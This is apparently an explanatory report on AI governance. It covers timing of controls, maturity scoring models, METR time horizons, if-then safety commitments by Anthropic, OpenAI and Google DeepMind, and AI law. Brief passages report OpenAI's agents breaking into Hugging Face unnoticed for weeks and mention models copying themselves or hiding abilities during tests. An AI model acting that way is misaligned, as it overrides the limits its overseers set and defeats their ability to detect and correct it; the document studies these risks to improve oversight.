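The original Act had done too little about "nudification" systems, which generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Lawmakers banned them only after they had come into wide use, in the same law that postponed some rules that had come too early. The ban has applied in the EU since 2 December 2026. It also covers general image generators if this misuse is foreseeable and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

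### When it pays to be early

Some AI governance that looks excessive today may be worth having in place before it is needed. A town pays firefighters who spend most of the day waiting because it can't recruit and train them after a fire has started. Whether the same reasoning applies to AI governance depends on how much of a burden it is while it sits unused and how bad it would be to introduce it too late.

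Suppose that a finished control costs k a month to maintain while nobody needs it. Once the danger arrives, each month without the control costs h in expected harm, but nobody knows when that will be. If a firm finishes the control one month later, it saves k if the danger still hasn't arrived and loses h if it has. Let p be the probability that the danger arrives before the control is ready. The saving and the loss balance when (1 − p)k = ph, so the firm should aim for

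p = k/(k + h).

The table applies this to a control that costs $2,000 a month to maintain. It assumes the danger is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40 months.

| Expected harm per month without the control | Acceptable chance of being late | Control ready by | When to start if it takes 3 months | When to start if it takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 50% | Month 20 | Month 17 | Month 8 |
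| $18,000 | 10% | Month 4 | Month 1 | 8 months ago |
| $198,000 | 1% | Within two weeks | More than 2 months ago | More than 11 months ago |

If the start date is in the past, the firm should begin at once and keep the system's authority small until the control is ready. But in the first row, even the firm with the slower control can wait eight months and learn more before it starts.

Deciding when to build a control is harder in practice because early controls can be badly designed. If a control built today has an even chance of needing replacement, half the money spent building it is wasted on average. This favours waiting when a few more months would show what to build. The case for waiting is strongest for narrow controls, such as a filter for one kind of trick. A tested way to cut off an AI agent's access, or staff who know how to investigate an incident, will probably be useful whatever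 goes wrong.

Governing too late is worse when the harm is permanent. If a firm can recover its money after a mistake, being late leads to some losses, but the firm learns what to fix. A person whose fabricated intimate images have spread online can't get them all back, and a company bankrupted by one large fraud can't use what it learned.

Acting late is usually the worse mistake when the harm is permanent or spreads quickly, and when a control takes longer to build than any warning is likely to allow. Acting early tends to be worse when people can easily undo the harm, when they can build the control quickly, or when the technology is likely to change so much that the control becomes useless.

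Unlike an idle fire brigade, which only costs money, a legal duty or a review committee burdens everyone it covers from the first day, whether or not the danger has arrived. It therefore often makes sense to build the capacity for oversight early and impose the burden later. The EU requested its standards 14 months before it published the AI Act, but that was still too late to meet the date it had chosen.

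The contractor's payroll filter is useful preparation if the firm plans to give the agent payroll access in March, since it can install the filter now and test it in February with invented salaries. If nobody at the firm can name a plan that would make the filter necessary, the filter is for show, and the time would be better spent addressing the agent's power to change suppliers' bank details.

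## How to measure governance maturity and the gap

The building contractor can list its agent's actions beside the controls that cover them to find any actions that have no control. To find out whether the existing controls work and are strong enough for this agent, the contractor also has to rate each control and compare the rating with what the agent requires.

Researchers, consultants and international bodies have produced many maturity scores for the first of these steps. Far fewer have taken the second step, which is necessary to identify a governance gap from a score.

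### How a maturity score is built

The designer of a maturity score has to choose which areas of governance to rate, how to define each level, what evidence to accept and how to combine the ratings. The model that Dotan and colleagues published in 2024 is a useful early example because it is based on a public framework instead of one company's view of good practice. This voluntary framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers learning about an AI system's risks, measuring them, reducing them and organising the work across a company.

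Dotan and colleagues turned the framework into 60 statements under nine topics, such as "We regularly evaluate and document security issues related to our AI systems." An assessor scores each statement and records the evidence beside it. The statements describe actions that someone can check rather than making abstract claims, such as that a company's AI is fair.

An assessor using the model can score the nine topics instead of the 60 statements, leave out statements that don't apply yet, or rate the whole organisation at once instead of each AI system. This flexibility makes the model practical for small firms, but a coarse rating can miss a weakness in the system that matters. If the contractor tests its scheduling software carefully but never tests its payments agent, it might still get a respectable company-wide score for measuring risk.

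Many earlier models came from technology and consulting companies, including Microsoft and Salesforce. Dotan and colleagues point out that such companies have an interest in how people define good governance. Earlier models also tend to assume a single route to maturity. Microsoft's, for example, puts support from senior management last, although in small firms the founder often starts the work.

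### A maturity model for AI agents

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, designed a newer model for companies that run AI agents. It rates four layers of governance:

| Layer | What the contractor would have to show |
|---|---|
| A single agent | Someone can observe, limit and interrupt the payments agent |
| Groups of agents | A mistake by one agent can't spread unnoticed to others |
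| Human supervision | Staff can keep up with what the agents do, even at the busiest time |
| Operation of all agents | Staff can test, monitor and reverse every change to an agent |

Each layer has a list of eight to ten types of control. Assessors count how many the company uses and give the layer a score between 0 and 1.

| Score | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 | No documented control from the list |
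| 0.25 | At least a quarter of the controls, on some working agents |
| 0.50 | At least half, on all critical agents, with measured coverage |
| 0.75 | All of them, on every agent, with drills at least once a year |
| 1 | The company also measures how well the controls work, for example how quickly it detects failures |

Only documents count as evidence, though interviews can help assessors find them. Two assessors score each layer independently and then settle any large differences.

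The overall score gives most of the weight to the weakest layer:

0.6 × lowest layer score + 0.4 × average layer score.

In the paper's worked example, a company scores 0.75, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 on four layers. Its average is about 0.56, but its overall score is only 0.375, which puts it at level 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Suppose the company can raise only one layer's score, by 0.25. The average rises by the same amount whichever layer the company picks. But the overall score rises to 0.40, still level 1, if the company improves its single-agent controls, which are already strong, and to 0.55, which is level 2, if it improves its weakest layer.

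Telukunta and colleagues justify this weighting with a review of 62 documented failures of AI agents, 82% of which involved more than one layer. Strong controls in one layer may not help much if the failure also involves a weak one. Language models did most of the classification and the lead author settled disagreements, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

The formula still lets strong layers partly make up for a missing one. A company with perfect scores in three layers and nothing in the fourth gets 0.30, which is enough for level 1 ("Controlled"). *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a single failed critical safety condition blocks a release regardless of the other scores.

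### What assessments of companies have found

*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,000 organisations in about 20 countries in February and March 2024. The researchers, from Stanford University and the consulting firm Accenture, questioned only top executives and excluded companies with annual revenue below about $500 million. They found significant progress, but also a gap between what organisations planned and what they carried out.

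The survey measured organisational maturity, such as a company's processes for identifying risks, separately from operational maturity, meaning the protections the company applied to its AI systems. For operational maturity, executives chose the risks relevant to their company, and the survey then covered only protections against those risks. A protection earned 100 points if it was fully in use and 0 otherwise, and the company's score was the average.

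This method can reward a company for overlooking risks. Suppose one company recognises a single risk and uses both of the listed protections against it, which gives it a score of 100. Another recognises five risks and uses seven of the ten listed protections. It scores only 70, although it recognises more risks and has more protections in place.

*Context Engineering* (2026) cites a 2026 Deloitte study that surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries. Of these, 21% had a mature governance model for AI agents, and about 75% planned to deploy agents within two years. These results don't show whether governance has improved since 2024, because the two surveys measured different things. Both also relied on executives' accounts of their own companies. In EY's survey, nearly half of the organisations admitted bypassing their own process for an urgent project.

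Telukunta and colleagues avoided self-ratings by scoring 35 companies' agent deployments from public documents such as case studies and engineering blogs. All 35 were rated level 0, with overall scores between 0 and 0.125. Most had some controls in three of the layers, but none showed any control over how agents affect one another.

That result is probably too harsh. The researchers counted anything undisclosed as absent, and companies have good reasons not to publish security details. Some of the systems may also have been single agents, which need little governance of interactions between agents. A zero in that layer would lower their score without there being a gap in governance.

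Another option is to leave a score undecided when evidence is missing. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) does this when rating one released version of an agent from 0 to 7. It rates 40 features of the agent, such as whether it can run without limit, and separately records how strong the evidence is, from written documentation to independent testing. An agent can't rise above level 2 until someone has shown its safety features working in actual runs.

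The researchers tried the model on 30 publicly available agents, using only code and documentation. Seventeen reached level 1 and one reached level 2. The other 12 got no level because the language models acting as judges were not given the necessary files. When the judges rated the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the researchers changed which evidence the judges received. A company that chooses which documents to show an assessor may therefore have considerable influence over its own score.

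### Scoring laboratories and countries

The best-known scorecard for AI developers is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies in six areas. The best overall grade was a C+. No company got higher than a D for existential safety, which concerns a company's plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. A company can therefore get a tolerable overall grade and a very poor one for preventing the worst outcomes. The grades also predate the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the changes laboratories made after it, so they are a poor guide to practice in December 2026.

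The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, grouped into six dimensions. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and researchers from Renmin University, a Beijing safety institute and Cambridge led the programme behind the report. The table gives the approximate share of countries that had "relatively stable arrangements" for some of the indicators.

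| Indicator | Share of countries |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | Two-thirds |
| Monitoring signs of risk | Two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Safety research | Nearly half |
| Independent verification | More than 40% |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Less than 40% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | A quarter |
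| Controlling deployment | A fifth |

Countries were strongest on institutions and weaker on testing, verification and accountability.

The researchers checked up to 130 facts about each country, such as whether it had an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They recorded each as yes or no using public sources, mainly laws and official websites. They then used fixed rules to place each country in one of five tiers for each indicator, and counted the top two tiers as relatively stable. They didn't add up points or rank countries, which avoids some of the problems with averages. They also checked separately whether a rule existed and whether it was used, so a country got no credit for enforcement just because it had passed a law.

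However, the tiers are harder to reach for some indicators than for others. A country can reach the second tier for standards with a national AI standard, membership of an international committee and a published plan. To reach the second tier for controlling deployment, its authorities must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, so a country with strong powers but no occasion to use them can't qualify. These uneven requirements may explain part of the difference between the top and bottom of the table, but not all of it, because the second tier for laws also requires official action on a specific AI product and more than half of the countries reached it.

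Missing evidence is a problem here too, because a "no" means that the researchers found nothing in the sources they searched, and some governments publish much less than others. The sample contains 13 high-income countries but only three from the lower-middle and low-income groups, so it is weak evidence about poorer countries in general. The assessment also counts EU law separately for France, Germany and Italy, and it leaves out military AI. Companies that develop or sell AI, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, contributed to the report.

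### Measuring the technology

To estimate the governance an AI system requires, an organisation also needs to know what the system can do. One of the most widely cited measures is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent can be expected to complete with a 50% success rate.

METR first pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

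1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the time horizon and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the agent would have an 80% chance of success on a ten-hour task, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. The value of b is invented, but the example shows how misleading a 50% horizon could be for someone who needs a dependable payments agent. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

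In November 2026, METR updated its results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold while an organisation builds a control that takes 12 months.

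The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR had them design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon is therefore weak evidence that an agent can decide whether an unusual payment is sensible.

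The trend is more certain than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift an individual horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured 40 hours might be 17 or 92. Correcting a mistake in METR's statistical model also lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

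Equal increases in the horizon don't always represent equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult tasks of different lengths are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

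#### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring this with perplexity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n words that actually come next, its perplexity is

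(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

For example, if a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity.

The measure needs no human volunteers, and testers can calculate it on any large body of text that the model hasn't seen. It should also still detect small improvements after models have solved nearly every task in a benchmark.

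Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that limiting perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Such training can make an agent much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

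Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit based on perplexity alone, since a laboratory could stay within it and still build far more capable agents. They are weaker against using perplexity as one measure among several. Both companies would be subject to any limit, so neither is neutral about how to set it.

### Subtracting one side from the other

An organisation can't subtract a maturity level of 3 from a time horizon of 40 hours. It first has to translate what it knows about the technology into a required level for each control. The contractor would consider what its agent can do, what it can reach and how many payments it makes, and then decide how good each control has to be. For each control,

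shortfall = required level − actual level,

or zero if the actual level is at least as high as the required one.

Suppose the contractor uses the five levels of the Capability Maturity Model and needs every control to be at level 3, where everyone follows one documented procedure.

| Control | Required | Actual | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment limits | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Records of the agent's actions | 3 | 4 | 0 |
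| Staff training | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Plan for handling incidents | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Checks on new bank details | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The average level is 3.4, so the contractor passes if it looks only at the average. But a fraudster who gets the agent to change a supplier's bank details has to defeat only the last control, which is two levels too low. The contractor should name that shortfall first, then list any others.

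The weighting from *The CASE Framework* would also reveal this problem, because it would turn these levels into an overall score of 1.96. But it doesn't account for what the agent requires. If the contractor removes the agent's power to change bank details, the required level for that control might fall to 1, which would eliminate the shortfall without changing any maturity rating. Conversely, if a new model can write and run its own scripts, the contractor may need level 5 records of its actions, and a control that used to exceed the requirement would become inadequate.

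The same table also shows excess governance. Four of the contractor's controls are one level higher than necessary. They may take little effort, or be useful preparation for a stronger agent, but the contractor should check whether some of that effort would be better spent on bank details.

Setting the required levels is the hardest part and takes judgment. A manager who wants to launch an agent has a reason to set them low, especially after seeing the actual ratings. It is safer if someone else sets them before the actual ratings are known and writes down the reasons.

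### Why levels are not quantities

Maturity levels are ranks, so they give the order of the levels but not the distance between them. Suppose checks at levels 1 to 5 catch 40%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% of bad payments. Averaging the levels treats the step from level 1 to level 2 as equal to the step from level 4 to level 5, although the first stops 40 more of every 100 bad payments and the second stops only four more.

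Subtraction has a milder form of the same problem. It reliably shows whether a control is below the required level, but a shortfall of 2 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a shortfall of 1, and a larger shortfall in one control doesn't necessarily matter more than a smaller one in another. For example, being one level short on the ability to stop the agent could be much more dangerous than being two levels short on staff training. The contractor should therefore consider the possible damage before deciding what to fix first.

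### Do higher scores reduce harm?

A company with better controls will probably suffer less harm, but there is little direct evidence that its maturity score predicts this. Dotan and colleagues left case studies of their model to later work. Naik and colleagues say their levels are not yet validated and propose a study to test them. Telukunta and colleagues mention a simulation that linked higher maturity to fewer incidents, but a simulation's results depend on what its designers assume about the effects of governance.

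Some scores do agree with expert opinion. Naik and colleagues describe CLEAR, a framework that combines an agent's accuracy with its cost, speed, reliability and other qualities. Fifteen people who manage deployments judged whether agents were ready for use. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.83 with CLEAR's scores and 0.41 with accuracy alone. This is encouraging, but the managers' judgments could be wrong in the same way as the scores.

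A better study would score many similar deployments, follow them for a year or two and compare their losses. Researchers would need an independent measure of those losses, such as bank records of money lost to fraud. Counts of the incidents that companies reported would be misleading, because a company with good monitoring finds more of its own failures.

Until such studies exist, companies can raise their scores in ways that may not make anyone safer. They can assess only their best-run systems, write policies that nobody follows or recognise fewer risks. Outside assessors can also be misled. Telukunta and colleagues accepted job advertisements as evidence in their study of 35 deployments, so a company could get credit for investing in oversight by advertising for an engineer to work on it, even if it never filled the post.

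### Measuring what controls do

An organisation can reduce these problems by measuring how its controls perform.

The time to detect and stop a failure is an especially useful measure because an organisation can calculate how short it has to be. Suppose the contractor's agent makes 20 payments an hour, averaging $2,000 each. If a fraudster redirects all of them, the contractor loses $40,000 an hour. If it can afford to lose $50,000, it has to notice the problem and stop the agent within 75 minutes. If staff need six hours to notice and another half an hour to stop the agent, they are five and a quarter hours too slow. Unlike maturity levels, hours are real quantities, so the contractor can subtract them and compare the results.

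The contractor has to decide in advance which event to measure detection time from. OpenAI understood what had happened about a week after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but about seven weeks after the first warning sign. Average detection times also leave out failures that nobody detects, so a company with poor monitoring can have an excellent average.

Drills help with this, because the organisers know about every failure they have planted. The contractor could slip forged invoices into the agent's queue, with the bank ready to block the payments, and count how many its controls catch. Small drills give only weak evidence. If the controls catch all of 20 forged invoices, the contractor can be 95% confident only that they would miss fewer than about 14% of similar ones. If they catch all of 300, the figure falls to about 1%. Real fraudsters will also try things the organisers haven't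 thought of, so the forgeries need to change from one drill to the next.

Drills can both test controls and keep them working. From their experience of running agents in large companies, Telukunta and colleagues report that emergency stops and procedures for reversing changes stayed useful only when staff practised them regularly. They give no figures, but the observation fits Humphrey's advice to judge a process by how people behave in a crisis.

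Organisations should also count the reviews that changed a decision, for example by delaying a launch, lowering a payment limit or removing a permission, and record the reasons. This is more informative than the number of completed reviews, which shows only that a committee met. Users of Claude Code approved nearly all of its permission requests, and a review committee can fall into the same habit.

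This count is ambiguous by itself. A committee that changes nothing may be careless or may be receiving excellent proposals. If managers reward changes, its members may start asking for trivial ones. The contractor can test the committee by occasionally submitting a proposal with a serious flaw, such as letting the same agent register a new supplier and pay it. If the committee approves the proposal, the contractor learns that it can miss a serious flaw, which 200 completed reviews had not revealed.

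## Making deployment conditional on oversight

Finding a governance gap protects people only if someone then holds the system back. A manager who discovers the gap a week before launch, with customers waiting, will be tempted to launch anyway. Several AI companies have tried to avoid this by making conditional, or "if-then", commitments in advance. They promise that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, they will not train, use or release it until certain safeguards are working.

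### The parts of a conditional commitment

A complete commitment specifies seven things. Suppose the building contractor worries that the next model behind its payments agent will be able to bypass payment limits by writing its own software.

| Part | What the contractor might write down |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The agent can get a payment through above its limit |
| Test | Before each model change, an outside tester has the agent try this on a copy of the accounts system |
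| Safeguards then required | The bank enforces the limit itself, and the agent's computer holds no other logins |
| Evidence that they work | The tester repeats the attempts with the safeguards on, and all of them fail |
| Action held back | Connecting the new model to the real bank account |
| Who decides | The finance director, who did not buy the agent |
| Exceptions | None, since staff can pay urgent invoices by hand |

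Leaving out any part makes the commitment easier to escape. Without a test, nobody has to admit that a model has crossed the threshold. If the contractor requires safeguards but no evidence that they work, a filter that catches nothing would meet the requirement. A broad exception can also make all the other parts ineffective.

It also matters which action the company makes conditional on oversight. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. A condition on release would have applied too late, but a condition on internal testing could have required the monitoring that the tests lacked.

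### Why capability and not a date

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and METR, then called ARC Evals, promoted the same idea. Anthropic based its "AI Safety Levels" on the biosafety levels used in US laboratories, where more dangerous microbes require stricter containment. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy, it explained that the original was meant to address risks that do not exist when a company writes its rules but could appear quickly. Between 2023 and 2026, its models went from being essentially chat programs to systems that could write and run code and use a computer by themselves.

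A company that ties safeguards to capability doesn't have to predict when dangerous capabilities will arrive. The European Union had to postpone its rules for high-risk AI because it had set a date for them before the standards existed. With a capability threshold, safeguards become due only when the technology reaches it, whether that happens early or late, which also avoids some excess governance.

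Holden Karnofsky argued in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that such promises can also suit people who disagree about AI. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help to make a biological weapon expects the condition never to be met, and so gives up little by agreeing to it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

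The disadvantage is that everyone can see when a date has passed, whereas someone has to measure a capability.

### How three companies' frameworks compare

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
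|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement, each rated High or Critical | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research |
| Test | No fixed tests; the company weighs all its evidence | Capability evaluations, summed up in a report | "Early warning" tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the threshold |
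| Safeguards | Existing weapons protections or better; more security and monitoring for automated research | Whatever "sufficiently" minimises the risk | Protection against theft of the model, and against misuse |
| Evidence | A Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases | A safeguards report | A safety case, meaning a structured argument that the risk is acceptable |
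| Action held back | None automatically; delay in two situations that depend on rivals | Release at High; at Critical, safeguards also during development | Release; for AI research, also large-scale internal use |
| Who decides | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on an internal group's advice | Internal governance bodies |
| Exceptions | Its recommendations for the whole industry do not bind it alone | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | What it adopts may depend on what other developers adopt |

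OpenAI's commitment is the closest to a simple condition on deployment. The company says it will not deploy a model rated High until it has reduced the risk enough. A High rating means roughly that the model could make existing routes to severe harm easier. According to The Decoder, OpenAI puts some other dangers, such as a model copying itself or hiding its abilities during tests, in a research category with weaker consequences.

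OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence for Astra's Critical rating in August 2026, two weeks before the company confirmed it. The rating did not stop Astra's release, but it raised OpenAI's costs. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its use of computing power. As the title suggests, OpenAI was also revising the framework, so its column in the table may soon be out of date.

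Anthropic relies more on argument than on fixed rules. Its *Risk Report* for August 2026 sets out numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and defends each one. Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review. A reader can dispute a claim more easily than a bare test score. But if nobody has said beforehand how strong an argument must be, the company can always judge its own argument good enough.

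### What became of Anthropic's commitment to pause

In 2023 Anthropic wrote, as quoted by PC Gamer, that its safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if development outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

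The company had already loosened several details by then. In October 2024 it replaced fixed tests with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models that needed the current one. It said that planning by level had added needless complexity because abilities do not arrive in neat groups.

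Version 3.0, published in February 2026, was a much larger change, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update yet. Anthropic now keeps one list of measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do, and another of measures it thinks every frontier developer should take. It does not promise to follow the second list if other developers don't.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for persuading others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. Third, some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and thinks achieving it would probably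 require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

It also argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped alone, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The current version still includes two promises to delay, both concerning "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will delay if it has or will soon have such a model and there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. That delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least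 as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if Anthropic has a close rival with weak safeguards, which is the situation that originally worried it. The company remains free to pause in any circumstances, as Anthropic (2026) made explicit in April, but it has not promised to do so outside these two cases.

According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic employees had privately described the old policy as binding. But the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

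Anthropic's argument about rivals is plausible, but the company already had rivals when it promised in 2023 to pause. Such a promise matters most when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it before reaching that point. In the new policy, Anthropic is more candid about what it will do, and the policy is easier to keep.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed training its next model. Anthropic did both voluntarily, which counts in its favour, but no rule stops it from reversing either decision at any time.

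### Can the law stop a release?

Anthropic points out that the principles behind these voluntary frameworks helped shape early AI law. Three sets of rules now matter most to frontier developers.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

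SB 53 can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the company still writes the promise in its framework. It may change that framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. Anthropic keeps a separate document for legal compliance, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break the law. Even for the smallest company that the main duties cover, the maximum fine for one violation is only 0.2% of annual revenue.

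New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law omits that ban, and neither state can stop a release under these laws.

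Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and to fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that gives companies a way to meet their duties under the Act. Developers of the most powerful models who sign its safety chapter promise to decide what level of risk is acceptable and to go ahead with a model only if its risk stays within that level. They also send their safety framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. The Commission's powers also cover companies that refused to sign the code, such as Meta.

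However, the Commission doesn't approve models in advance, so it will usually be responding to a model people already use. Its power is also limited to the European market.

Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for the United States to go further than the state laws, which it describes as transparency measures that suited a time when nobody knew what form the risks would take. The essay compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes that qualified outsiders test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could then block a model that failed. A company that can easily afford such tests might gain from a rule that burdens smaller rivals, although a threshold based on computing power would exempt most of those rivals.

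### Claude Opus 4: when a test gives no clear answer

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. In one of its trials, people using the model wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people who had only the internet. Even with this result, Anthropic had not established that the model needed the safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

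Treating "we can't rule it out" as "yes" is sensible when leaving out needed safeguards would be much worse than adding unnecessary ones. If Anthropic's safeguards were unnecessary, it spent some money and its filters blocked some harmless questions. If they were needed and it had left them out, the model might have helped someone plan a biological attack. The rule also gives a developer a reason to improve its tests, since only a convincing result would let it drop the safeguards.

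This was a fairly easy case, though. The safeguards were ready, and Anthropic later said they had been feasible at reasonable cost. The case shows that a company will keep an if-then promise when the cost is reasonable, but not what Anthropic would have done if the filters had needed another six months.

Anthropic had also narrowed the standard eight days earlier, when version 2.2 of its policy stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as an employee who knows the company's systems well. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger was many people getting past the filters, not one employee stealing the model. That may be correct, but because the change came a week before a launch, outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic was correcting the standard or making it easier to meet in time.

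### Claude Mythos Preview: releasing to defenders first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and that it would not offer the model to the general public. Through Project Glasswing, it instead gave access to large technology companies and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool.

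A deployment gate can give some users access before others. This works well for cybersecurity because the same ability helps attackers and defenders, and a defender who gets access first can permanently fix a vulnerability. It would be less useful for biological weapons because the human body can't be patched the way software can.

Restricted release also has drawbacks. A private company decided who would get protection first, and a hospital or small town outside the programme had to wait for its suppliers to fix their products before it could install the updates. The head start lasts only until someone else offers a comparable model more widely. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity less than five months later.

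None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers cyberattacks, so the company's best-known decision to hold back a model in 2026 was a judgment made outside those thresholds. Its judgment was better than the thresholds in this case, but a less cautious company with the same thresholds could have released the model without breaking any commitment. A framework therefore also needs a way to respond to dangers that its thresholds don't cover.

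### Kimi K3.1 Pro: a release nobody can recall

Anthropic and OpenAI can change their filters or close a customer's account after release because their models run on computers they control. An open-weight developer publishes the model itself, so anyone can copy it, run it privately and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. The company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate but left its score far above its predecessor's 33%.

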